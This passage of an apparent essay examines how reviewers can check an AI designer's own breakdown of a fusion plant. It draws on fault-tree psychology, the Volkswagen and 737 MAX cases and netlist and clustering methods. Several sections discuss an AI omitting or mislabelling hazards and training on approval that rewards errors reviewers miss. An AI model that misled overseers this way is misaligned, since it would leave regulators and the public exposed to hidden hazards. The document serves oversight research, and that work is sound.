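Suppose developers then train an AI to produce designs like the approved ones. The AI might learn to avoid dangerous pairs, as intended, or it might learn to draw a boundary between the members of each pair. Reviewers approve the design in either case, so their approval doesn't particularly favor avoiding the pairs over separating them.

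Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, make a similar argument about AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that such research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is secretly working against its developers. When developers train an AI on human approval, its remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

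They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't make and that reviewers therefore wouldn't think to look for. Their example is an AI that tests another AI for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the test's file name, where the AI being tested might see it. Some of an AI's arguments might also rely on concepts that people can't follow, and in a plant these concepts could appear as labels.

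Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about research, not power plants, and they rely mostly on reasoning rather than experiment. They cite current failures, such as mathematical proofs that look convincing but are false, though they accept that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

The argument is about tasks that have no clear criterion and that people judge badly. Much of plant engineering does have clear criteria, since a weld either holds at the required pressure or leaks. Deciding where one subsystem ends and which couplings are worth declaring is closer to the tasks the argument describes. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that most fields correct their errors by trying things and seeing what fails, which is too dangerous with a very capable AI. A fusion plant is somewhere in between. Engineers can test its pumps and run it at low power first, but they would not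 want to rely on experience to discover its worst accident.

Another reason for doubt is that reviewers will approve very few fusion plants, so developers will have little approval data to train on. Selection is more likely to come from simulated reviews, or from reviews of smaller products that an AI has designed in large numbers. Selection can also happen within a single project. If reviewers reject a design and the AI resubmits it, the new version may pass because the AI changed the hardware or because it changed the description. Reviewers can partly guard against this by asking for a list of physical changes after each rejection and treating a new boundary as a reason to look again.

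### Don't human applicants do the same?

Human applicants also write their own documentation, choosing the names, the boundaries and what to declare. The NRC's *Technical basis to review hazard analysis of digital safety systems* (2014) was meant for staff reviewing an applicant's own hazard analysis, a task for which the agency then had no explicit guidance. Regulators have relied on applicants' descriptions of their own designs for decades, so an AI designer may seem to change little.

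Much of the difference comes from novelty rather than from AI. When regulators know a type of product well, they can supply part of the list of things to check. US emissions rules define an "auxiliary emission control device" as any element of a design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. Applicants must describe and justify every one. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, admitted that its larger diesel engines had at least three that it had not disclosed. Regulators could recognise this as an omission because they had already defined the category. They could not do so for a part that nobody has imagined, and they would have the same problem if a human team designed a novel plant.

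Using an AI designer may remove some other protections, though. At a large engineering firm, many people know what is in the design, and some of them may object. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. The company's emails also showed investigators what people had known. If one AI produces the design, the parts list and the explanations, there may be no colleague who knows what it left out.

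This protection was slow, however. A supervisor overruled the engineers in 2006 and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Volkswagen sold cars with the software for years, and about 585,000 vehicles had it. The deception began to be exposed in 2014, when Volkswagen employees and regulators learned the results of a West Virginia University study of emissions on the road. The researchers didn't need a complete list of the software's functions to find that two of their three cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

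Human applicants can also face punishment. The Justice Department announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty, pay $4.3 billion, and accept three years of probation and an independent monitor. Nobody can usefully fine an AI, but a company would presumably still have to apply for permission to build the plant. Regulators could punish that company, so it would have a strong incentive to check the AI's work. Its engineers might also have more time than the regulator and better access to the AI. But if they start from the AI's division of the design into parts, they can miss the same hazard as the regulator, and the threat of a fine won't help them find it.

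After such failures, regulators and engineers have sometimes changed how they test rather than asking for better documents. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, announced in September 2015 that it would screen vehicles for defeat devices. After the loss of Ariane 5, the European Space Agency introduced deliberate overlaps between tests of equipment, rocket stages and the whole system, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*. It also wanted information to flow both ways, so that the people testing a unit would know how the rocket would use it. These measures make a review depend less on any single boundary, whoever drew it.

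Reviewers can ask an AI designer to divide the whole plant again, along different lines, as often as they like. A human firm could rarely offer this, because each new breakdown would take months and probably cost extra. But if the AI forgot the drain valve the first time, or is hiding it, the new breakdown may also leave it out, and another AI with similar training might make the same mistake.

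## Do reviewers notice when a supplied breakdown omits or mislabels something?

In the earlier example of the missing drain valve, nobody checked the valve because it wasn't on the AI's list. Real reviewers can ask what else should be on a list, and since the 1970s psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving them deliberately incomplete lists. The safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX airliners, two of which crashed within five months, is a well-documented case involving a misleading description.

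### Reasons why a car won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into the things that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks when a system is too new, or fails too rarely, for statistics to be much help. Somebody has to choose the branches, so a fault tree is a kind of breakdown, of failures rather than hardware.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how the choice of branches affects people's judgment of the whole, using a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. In the main experiment, three groups of college students looked at different versions of the tree (described in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

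The full version had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. The branches listed more specific causes, such as lights left on or a corroded terminal. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The third group's tree had those three but lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems.

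The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused.

Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches that the second group couldn't see. If the second group had fully allowed for those branches, it would have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put 14% there.

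| Who saw the trees | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches removed | "Other" if people had fully allowed for them | Share of the missing weight that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The share that people give to "all other problems" is in effect their estimate of how much the list leaves out. By that measure, students thought the first pruned tree was nearly as complete as the full one, although it lacked half of the full tree's named branches.

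Most of the missing weight went to the branches still in the diagram. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%. An omission therefore also makes the remaining items look more important. If plant review managers divide testing time among parts in proportion to the trouble they expect from each, they will spend some of the time a missing part needed on the listed parts.

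### How much experience helps

The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw the first pruned version. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students had been.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the weight of the missing branches to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students given the same tree. They still missed more than half of it, even though the missing branches included the ignition system, which a mechanic should remember. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

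Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), a later set of experiments, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but that even they didn't fully allow for what was missing.

This is fairly reassuring for reviews of a conventional tokamak, which experts know about as well as mechanics know cars, but less so for a new kind of plant, which no reviewer knows that well.

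### Perhaps people simply trusted the diagram

One could argue that the students gave a low figure for "all other problems" because they sensibly trusted the researcher, not because they failed to think. Someone handed a diagram of reasons why cars don't start might reasonably assume that it includes the main ones.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. They varied the credibility of the cover story they gave participants. They also examined separately which causes people could think of and how people sorted causes into categories.

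The shortfall was mainly due to availability. People judge something to be common if examples of it come easily to mind, and causes under a missing heading came to mind less easily. Ambiguity about which category a cause belonged to made the shortfall worse. Credibility explained none of it, although participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should look like.

If this applies to plant reviews, telling reviewers to distrust the AI isn't enough, because suspicion alone doesn't bring the missing valve to mind. But the experiment varied only the credibility of a cover story, which is very different from telling engineers that a designer may be hiding something. Reviewers given that warning might insist on tests of the whole plant, which could reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

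The finding about ambiguity is another reason to worry about labels an AI has invented. A student may be unsure whether a bad switch belongs under "starting system" or "ignition system", but knows roughly what each name covers. If a plant has a subsystem called "boundary conditioning", reviewers could assume that almost any fault near the plasma belongs there and that somebody has already considered it.

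### Asking reviewers to add causes of their own

If people overlook missing causes because they don't think of them, it seems sensible to ask them for more causes before they estimate anything. Each reviewer of the lithium and water systems might have to write down several ways the plant could fail that the AI's documents don't mention.

Ofir's second experiment complicates this. People asked to think of more reasons for failure then gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked to think of fewer. The longer task felt harder, and participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed.

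The third and fourth experiments suggest that people who know relatively little about a subject are most at risk of this mistake. They relied on how easy it felt to recall causes, while people who knew more relied on the causes they actually recalled. Every reviewer of a novel design knows relatively little in one important respect. An engineer who struggles to think of a tenth way for an unfamiliar lattice to fail may conclude that the lattice is safe, when the struggle actually comes from nobody having seen one fail.

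The exercise is still worth doing, because a reviewer who writes down "drain valve between lithium and sump" has corrected the list, whatever estimate they then give. But managers should have reviewers list causes and estimate them in separate steps. They could ask many reviewers for two or three causes each and pool the results, rather than ask one reviewer for thirty. They also shouldn't treat everyone running out of ideas as evidence that the list is complete.

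### Longer lists make a design look worse

The way a designer arranges the branches also affects how dangerous the whole system looks. In a second study that Slovic and colleagues report, people who saw a tree with some causes pruned gave a lower estimate of how often cars fail to start, from all causes together, than people who saw the full tree.

Dividing a branch has the opposite effect. For example, the psychologists split the ignition branch into an ignition system and a distribution system, and divided its specific causes between the two. On average, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when they saw it as two branches instead of one. At that rate, a hazard that reviewers would give 14% of the blame as one item would get about 18% as two. A designer could make a hazard look minor by combining it with something else under one heading, without leaving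 anything out.

The amount of detail within a branch made little difference. When the tree only mentioned a branch, people could still estimate quite accurately how troublesome it would look if fully described. But the participants already knew what a battery was, and a brief mention of an unfamiliar part would probably help reviewers much less.

This puts a thorough designer at a disadvantage. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by explaining why each possible leak is improbable. Some listeners may come away thinking they hadn't realised so much could go wrong. Now suppose two AI systems design equally safe fusion plants, and one describes 40 ways its plant could fail while the other describes 15. Reviewers may well prefer the second. If developers train later systems on such decisions, they will reward short lists, whether a list is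 short because the plant is simple or because entries are missing.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that people who present information about risks have considerable power to manipulate how others see those risks. They add that people may mislead themselves in the same way when they casually decide how to organise what they know.

### From cars to fusion plants

The experiments measured consistency between groups rather than accuracy. Slovic and colleagues used the answers of people who saw the full tree to calculate what each group given a pruned tree "should" have answered, and did not compare either set of answers with repair records. Even among people who saw the full tree, mechanics blamed the battery for 41% of failures and students for 26%. Since splitting a branch increases the share of failures people assign to it, a tree with many branches may lead them to overestimate the causes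 it names. The full tree was therefore not necessarily right, but people's estimates did change with the tree they received, which is enough for a designer to influence a review through the breakdown it supplies.

Real reviewers also have advantages that the students lacked. They work in teams for months, they have drawings and simulations as well as a list, and part of their job is to look for gaps. They should do better than someone who fills in one page of estimates.

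It is hard to say how much better, because professionals with plenty of time have missed things too. Slovic and colleagues give two examples. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Engineers knew both types of machine well. But these are famous failures, and nobody keeps a similar record of the omissions that reviewers caught.

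The biggest difference is that a car has a standard breakdown into parts. Every student in the experiment had presumably heard of an ignition system and only had to remember it. Reviewers of a new kind of plant may have no standard breakdown to recall, so there is good reason to expect them to do worse than the mechanics.

Unfamiliarity might also help, by making reviewers more cautious. A sensible engineer facing a machine unlike any other might put half of the risk under "all other problems". But it is hard to know how much to allow. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers were asked a fairly ordinary engineering question, how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges were too narrow to include it. This would happen only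 once in 128 attempts if the ranges were as reliable as the engineers thought and their errors were independent.

Even a small chance of an omission can add as much to the estimated risk as everything on the list. Suppose reviewers calculate that a plant's listed hazards have a one in a million chance of causing a major accident each year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the list omits a hazard with a one in 10,000 chance of causing one each year. That possible omission adds another one in a million, which doubles the estimate. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power quoted by Slovic and colleagues, went further in 1976. He argued that reactors were so complex that their safety analyses were likely to contain serious errors, which made very small calculated accident probabilities meaningless.

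A more direct test would have engineers review a machine they don't recognise. Researchers could choose a design with a known hazard and give some teams documents that properly describe the part responsible, others documents that omit or mislabel it, and a third group only the drawings. They could then compare how many teams in each group find the hazard. This would cost far more than asking students about cars, but very little compared with the cost of a power plant.

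### "An addition to Speed Trim"

The experiments deal with omissions. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when reviewers are told about a part but its description makes it sound routine.

The Boeing 737 MAX was the thirteenth model of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967, so its reviewers had about as much precedent as reviewers ever get. One new feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could be triggered by a single faulty sensor. This software could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

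Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the second aircraft began to dive within minutes of take-off while its pilots struggled to bring the nose up.

At an internal Boeing meeting in 2013, the participants planned to limit their use of the name MCAS outside the company and to describe it as "an addition to Speed Trim", an existing function that also moved the stabilizer automatically. The minutes recorded a concern that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the minutes among about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing,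 the FAA, airlines and others, and the committee discussed them in a letter to the head of the FAA in November 2021.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid the word "new". The chief engineer of the 737 MAX told the committee that one aim of the design was to let pilots qualify without training in a flight simulator. If regulators had looked at MCAS as a separate function, they might have required that training.

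The description was technically true. MCAS did add to the aircraft's automatic control of the stabilizer, and an inspector who traced its commands would have found them going to the same surface. But it was misleading about what MCAS was for. Trimming an aircraft means setting its controls so that it flies steadily without constant pressure from the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA convened after the crashes, concluded that MCAS did not trim the aircraft but used the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt in the pilot's hands. The regulations had never accounted for such a use.

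A reviewer who asked only whether MCAS was an addition to Speed Trim could have answered yes and moved on. The "structural support" next to the lithium could pass the same way. To find the problem, reviewers have to ask what else the part does and what happens if it does that at the wrong moment.

### What the regulators knew

The FAA knew about MCAS. But according to the joint review, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, the agency received information about it in fragments that went to disconnected groups, which made it difficult for anyone to recognise the system's implications.

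This makes it hard to say how much harm the wording did by itself. A plainer name might not have helped if the details had still been scattered among groups that didn't share them. But a group that received only one fragment had little reason to ask for the rest if it thought it was reading about a small extension of something familiar.

The joint review team believed that if FAA staff had had full details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document for analysing a feature that existing rules don't cover. The team thought the paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column. Both steps are plausible, but they are guesses the team made after two crashes had revealed the problem.

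Other things went wrong as well. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, production pressure, and weak FAA oversight, and wrote that no single failure caused the crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and other readers might divide the blame differently. The minutes are stronger evidence about the wording, since Boeing employees wrote them years before anyone was under investigation.

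Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. The joint review's finding points to a more specific weakness, which is that the rules covered the ways earlier aircraft had used a stabilizer. A new use could therefore comply without anyone examining it properly.

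### Who meant to mislead whom?

In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had, through two of its technical pilots, deceived the FAA group that evaluates aircraft. The department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees, and had no help from senior management.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure disagreed, because the minutes show several people agreeing to the plan and identify none of them as technical pilots. A committee member asked Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, whether others at Boeing had played down MCAS. Dickson said he wasn't aware of any particular individuals, but that MCAS was critical to safety and should have been in the materials.

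The contents of the documents matter more to a reviewer than how many people intended to mislead. An honest engineer might also have described MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, perhaps because the software was arranged that way, and the FAA would have received the same description.

Intent does matter afterwards, when people try to learn what went wrong. Investigators found a written reason in Boeing's minutes, as they did in Volkswagen's emails. An AI designer might choose a similar phrase without ever stating why, so even a complete log of its work might not include such a plain explanation.

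The minutes also show that a second reviewer is not always enough. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA knew both the real name and the proposed description, and still agreed to use the description. If a company uses a second AI to approve the labels its designer AI has chosen, the second AI will need some reason to object that the first one lacks.

### An alert that was on the list but didn't work

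The 737 MAX also had a simpler mismatch between its documents and its hardware. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the sensors for angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) gave conflicting readings. The alert didn't work on more than 80% of the aircraft.

Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and decided to postpone the fix for about three years, until it introduced a new version of the aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company kept building aircraft with the fault and did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots until after the Lion Air crash, more than a year later. Here too, an employee acting on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay.

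Boeing said that the fault was not a safety issue. In its letter, the committee did not dispute this and treated the fault as a failure of accountability. The FAA held that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft Boeing built. The episode therefore does little to explain why the aircraft crashed, but it shows that an approved list can be wrong about a real machine for more than a year while the regulator, the customers and the people who operate it all rely on it.

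This kind of error is relatively easy to find, because an inspector can take the approved list to a finished aircraft or power plant and test each item. To find the drain valve missing from the list, inspectors would have to start from the pipes and check which entry each one belongs to.

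## Can boundaries be worked out from the design itself?

An inspector who starts from the pipes can find a valve that the AI's list omits. Reviewers could check the whole breakdown in a similar way. They would ignore the AI's names and boundaries, find out which elements affect which, and group the elements on that evidence alone. They could then compare this independent breakdown with the AI's, though the method can only work if the design's elements fall into groups.

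### Why designs tend to have groups

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems often divide into groups of parts. Parts within a group usually affect one another much more strongly than parts in different groups do. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will have almost the same temperature after several hours, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Someone with thermometer readings but no floor plan could work out which cubicles share a room by noticing which ones reached similar temperatures first.

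For the first few hours, each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Later, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures. This is roughly why engineers can review a large plant in parts. If the boundaries fall where the parts interact weakly, a team can study its own subsystem closely and needs only a few summary figures about the rest.

Simon used a square table to record the rate of heat flow between every two cubicles. If cubicles from the same room are listed together, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are small. Engineers use a similar table, called a design structure matrix, to record which elements of a machine affect which.

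Simon also explained why such systems are common. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. One must start over whenever he is interrupted, while the other builds stable pieces of about ten parts and loses only the piece he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker takes thousands of times as long to finish a watch. We therefore mostly see systems that can form from stable pieces.

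A construction company also has to build a plant in stages that hold together, so reviewers can expect some structure. But an optimiser that varies a whole design inside a simulation doesn't have to work in stages, and it may give one part several jobs. Urania, the program that searched for gravitational-wave detectors, gave one beam splitter the jobs of two mirrors. The pieces that workers assemble also may not match the groups of elements that affect one another once the plant runs.

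Someone also has to decide how weak a coupling must be before a boundary can cross it. Simon pointed out that in chemistry, a threshold just below the strength of the bonds inside molecules divides matter into molecules, and a lower threshold would leave larger groups. He also thought the choice of smallest part was "somewhat arbitrary" for most natural systems. In a plant, that choice can hide a hazard. If the AI lists a lithium vessel and the water pipe running through it as one element, the table has no cell for the coupling between them.

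### From a parts list to a breakdown

Reviewers would start with a list of elements and measure the couplings between them, for instance by warming one element slightly in a simulation and recording the effect on all the others. Each run would fill one row of a table of couplings. A plant with 10,000 elements has about 50 million pairs, but 10,000 runs would cover them all for one kind of disturbance.

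Next, a program groups the elements so that strong couplings mostly fall inside groups. Reviewers compare these groups with the AI's subsystems and investigate the differences. Software engineers already do something similar with a method called a reflexion model, which lists where an engineer's high-level picture of a program differs from one extracted from its code (*A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery*, 2026).

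If the AI has put two strongly coupled elements in different parts, reviewers should check the documentation for a declared interface between them. If it has grouped elements that barely affect one another into one part, reviewers should ask why. The reason may be harmless, such as a shared supplier or maintenance crew.

Reviewers can find undeclared couplings without grouping anything, by checking whether the AI's list of interfaces includes the coupling that each large number in the table represents. This may be the most useful check, because it doesn't depend on anybody's boundaries. Grouping still helps when the table is too big to read cell by cell, or when reviewers need to decide which team should study what.

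### How a program scores a breakdown

The program needs some way to tell a good grouping from a bad one. The most popular score was modularity when Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, studied its weaknesses. The formula is:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here L is the total weight of the couplings inside a group, and m is the total weight of all couplings in the design. d is the sum of the coupling weights of each element in the group, so a coupling between two members counts twice. The first term is the share of all coupling that falls inside the group. The second is the share we would expect there if the same elements had their couplings rearranged at random. A score near 1 means far more coupling lies inside groups than we would expect by chance. Putting the whole design in one group always scores 0.

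Suppose a design has six elements. Elements a, b and c are magnet coils that pull on one another. Elements d, e and f are cooling channels that share a water supply. Each channel also cools one coil, so a is coupled to d, b to e, and c to f. The couplings among the coils and among the channels all have weight 1, and each coil-to-channel coupling has weight w. The design structure matrix looks like this:

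| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 1 | 1 | w | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | w |
| **d** | w | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **e** | 0 | w | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| **f** | 0 | 0 | w | 1 | 1 | – |

One obvious way to divide the design puts the coils in one subsystem and the channels in another, which gives two triangles. The other makes three pairs, each with a coil and its channel.

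If w is 1, the total weight m is 9 and each element has a coupling weight of 3. A triangle has L = 3 and d = 9, so it contributes 3/9 − (9/18)², or about 0.083, and the two triangles together score 0.17. A pair has L = 1 and d = 6, so it contributes 1/9 − (6/18)², which is 0, and the program would therefore choose the triangles.

If w is 2, then m is 12 and each element has a weight of 4. A triangle now contributes 3/12 − (12/24)², which is 0. A pair contributes 2/12 − (8/24)², or about 0.056. The three pairs together score 0.17, so the program would choose the pairs.

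| Weight of each coil-to-channel coupling | Score for two triangles | Score for three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1.43 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |

The order switches at a coupling weight of about 1.43, so two careful engineers who estimated that weight at 1.2 and 1.6 would draw different boundaries around the same six elements.

The top row matters most if the AI supplies the data. Suppose the AI divides the plant into coils and channels but doesn't mention that each channel affects its coil. Reviewers who cluster the declared couplings will then give that breakdown its highest score in the table, 0.50. The omission makes the AI's own boundaries look better, whether or not the AI intended it, so reviewers have to measure the couplings themselves.

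Reviewers also have to decide which couplings to count. Counting only forces groups the coils together, while counting only heat groups each coil with its channel. Force and heat have no natural conversion between them, so combining them into a single weight involves a judgment. Reviewers could instead keep a separate table for each kind of coupling and group the elements once for each table. When two elements share a group for heat but not for force, the thermal and structural teams probably need to talk.

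### Recovering the structure of unlabelled chips

Most tests of how well outsiders can recover a design's structure have used computer chips. A chip designer writes a readable description in terms of counters, memories and arithmetic. Software then turns it into a netlist, which lists thousands or millions of simple logic gates and the wires between them. Reverse engineers try to work back from the netlist to a readable description.

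*SoK* (2026), a review of 187 papers, describes the usual steps for analysing a circuit: dividing the gates into groups, identifying what each group does, reconstructing the overall procedure, and working out what it is for. Several methods for the first step assume, as Simon did, that connections are denser inside a module than between modules. Researchers have concentrated on the first two steps, and no program performs all four reliably.

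In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) removed every name from a set of netlists and cut each netlist into pieces. Separate AI agents rewrote the pieces as readable code, and a formal tool checked that each rewrite did exactly what the original gates did. The researchers counted a design as recovered if the final description passed a similar formal check and used at least 60% fewer basic logic operations than the netlist.

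They tried 21 combinations of AI model and chip design. Their method recovered 17, while models that received the whole netlist at once recovered 6. The difference was even larger for single attempts, where 88 of 119 runs succeeded with the pieces and 7 of 152 succeeded with the whole netlist.

Small pieces alone weren't enough. In the successful method, each piece contained all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related registers, the small memory cells that hold a chip's state. The researchers also tried four other ways of cutting on one or two designs, and none led to a recovery. Two of these were Leiden, a program that looks for densely connected groups, much as modularity does, and a method that cuts as few wires as possible. Both failed in all 12 of their runs, although the tool still checked every piece.

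This suggests that reviewers are unlikely to get useful boundaries by feeding a table into a general clustering program. The successful division relied on knowledge of how digital circuits work, but not of the particular chip. Plant engineers could try something similar by taking each important quantity, such as the temperature of a coil or the amount of tritium in a loop, and grouping every element that helps determine how it changes next. Whether this would work for a power plant is a guess, since the experiment covered fairly small digital chips.

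The method also had trouble with some very small designs. Two of the models failed every time on a controller with 111 gates. The largest design the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and one run out of four succeeded. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate processor in one run out of two. Commercial processors are far larger, with billions of transistors.

Efe and colleagues also checked whether the AI models were recalling published designs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered a public serial controller from the whole netlist in four of five attempts. When they changed the controller's behaviour in four places, the same model returned little more than a copy of the gates in all five attempts. The method that worked on pieces of the netlist recovered the changed version in all three runs, even with a smaller model. A method that does well on public designs may therefore do worse on a plant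 that resembles nothing in the model's training data.

### False names and false elements

In one part of the experiment, the researchers gave the netlists misleading names, as a dishonest designer might, and eight of nine runs still succeeded. The false names did little harm because the method works from the connections between gates.

They then hid what the gates do, for example by listing every AND gate as an OR gate. On a design with only 43 gates, 379 interpretations remained possible even after a simulation had ruled out others. When the researchers tested the true interpretation against eight alternatives, it gave the most compact description, but only by a narrow margin. The formal tool could prove that a description matched a guess about the gates, but not that the guess was right.

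Reviewers of a fusion plant should expect the same difference. If they work from measured couplings, they can largely ignore a misleading subsystem name. An error in the designer's description of the elements is much worse, because every later step relies on that description. For example, the designer might list a valve that closes when it loses power as one that opens.

Chips are also an unusually favourable case, because a netlist lists every gate and every intended connection, and a tool can prove mathematically that a rewrite behaves identically. Almost all the methods that *SoK* reviews assume an error-free netlist, which the review calls unrealistic for netlists extracted from physical chips. It also notes that researchers test some methods only on circuits in which no optimiser has merged logic across module boundaries. An AI that optimises a plant as a whole may do that kind of merging.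 Even for chips, some earlier programs that search netlists for arithmetic don't recover everything in a 2022 set of test problems, according to *RTLREX* (2026).

### When the names do most of the work

Software engineers face the same task with old programs whose structure has drifted from the original plan. An expert may need hundreds of hours to recover the structure of a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, according to *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Automatic tools are faster but can give odd results. One tool divided a project of 2,305 files into 241 modules, with 246 files in one module and a single file in each of 80 others.

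Zhang and colleagues ran ten such tools on nine projects with published structures, then had a language model revise the results. The revisions closed between 18% and 43% of the gap to a perfect match, depending on the measure.

Their method also gives less weight to a link with a file that many other files use, because sharing a utility is weak evidence that files belong together. Simon had a similar problem with economies, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. In a power plant, the electricity supply and the cooling water would be linked to most other parts. Giving such links less weight makes sense for finding tidy groups, but safety reviewers particularly want to know about a shared supply, since its failure could disable many elements at once. They should list shared services separately before they reduce any weights.

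Another recent method does better by relying on names. *Embedding Software Intent* (He, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that groups classes, the units into which Java programmers divide code, by reading only their full names. On 20 Java projects, its groups matched the developers' own modules more closely than those of four rival methods, by 11 to 21 percentage points. The match got worse when the researchers supplied the complete code of each class.

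This is a good result for people who maintain software, but it shouldn't reassure a reviewer who distrusts the designer. The names come from the designer, so a program that reads them will tend to reproduce the designer's breakdown. The test also scores the program on how closely it matches the developers' modules, while a safety reviewer looks for places where the designer's boundaries are wrong.

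Methods that use only the connections tend to agree with existing labels much less. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared groups found from connections alone with labelled groups in a collection of networks, and the match was poor for every method tried. Reviewers who break the design down themselves should therefore expect many differences from the AI's version, most of them probably harmless. They will need a way to decide which differences to investigate first, and a sensible start is any undeclared coupling that involves something hazardous.

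### Several good answers

Even with perfect measurements, the score may not pick out one breakdown. Good and colleagues showed that if a network has k clear groups, at least 2^(k − 1) ways of merging some of them score almost as well. With 20 groups of similar size, there are more than half a million alternatives, and merging any two groups lowers the score by at most 0.005.

A grouping that looks wrong can get the highest score. Good and colleagues considered 24 tight clusters of five elements, joined in a ring by single links. The obvious grouping, with each cluster as its own group, scores 0.8674, but merging neighbouring clusters into 12 groups scores 0.8712.

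In a network of the chemical reactions inside a bacterium, the high-scoring groupings differed mostly in their largest groups. A reviewer therefore can't assume that alternative groupings differ only in small details.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, went further and proved that the connections in a network aren't enough to identify a single true grouping, because different processes, each with its own groups, could have produced the same connections. Their example is a karate club of 34 members that split after a dispute. One good way to divide the members based on their friendships follows the two factions, but another, which separates leaders from followers, scores higher on a standard model.

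Peel and colleagues also proved that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible grouping problem. This is less of a problem in practice because the average includes problems that no engineer would ever meet. They acknowledge that one method can still be better for a particular kind of network, and that the best grouping depends on what people will use it for.

Reviewers want breakdowns that put dangerous combinations in front of someone who will recognise them, which doesn't require a single correct breakdown. Having half a million good ones may be an advantage, since different breakdowns put different elements together. Reviewers could generate several high-scoring breakdowns and give them to different teams.

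Peel and colleagues also offer a direct test of the designer's groups. It measures how well the groups explain the connections, then repeats the calculation many times with the group labels shuffled at random. If the shuffled labels do as well, the designer's groups have no detectable relation to the connections. They applied the test to nine networks of malaria genes, with each gene labelled by the parasite genome it came from. In eight of the networks, these labels did not do significantly better than shuffled ones.

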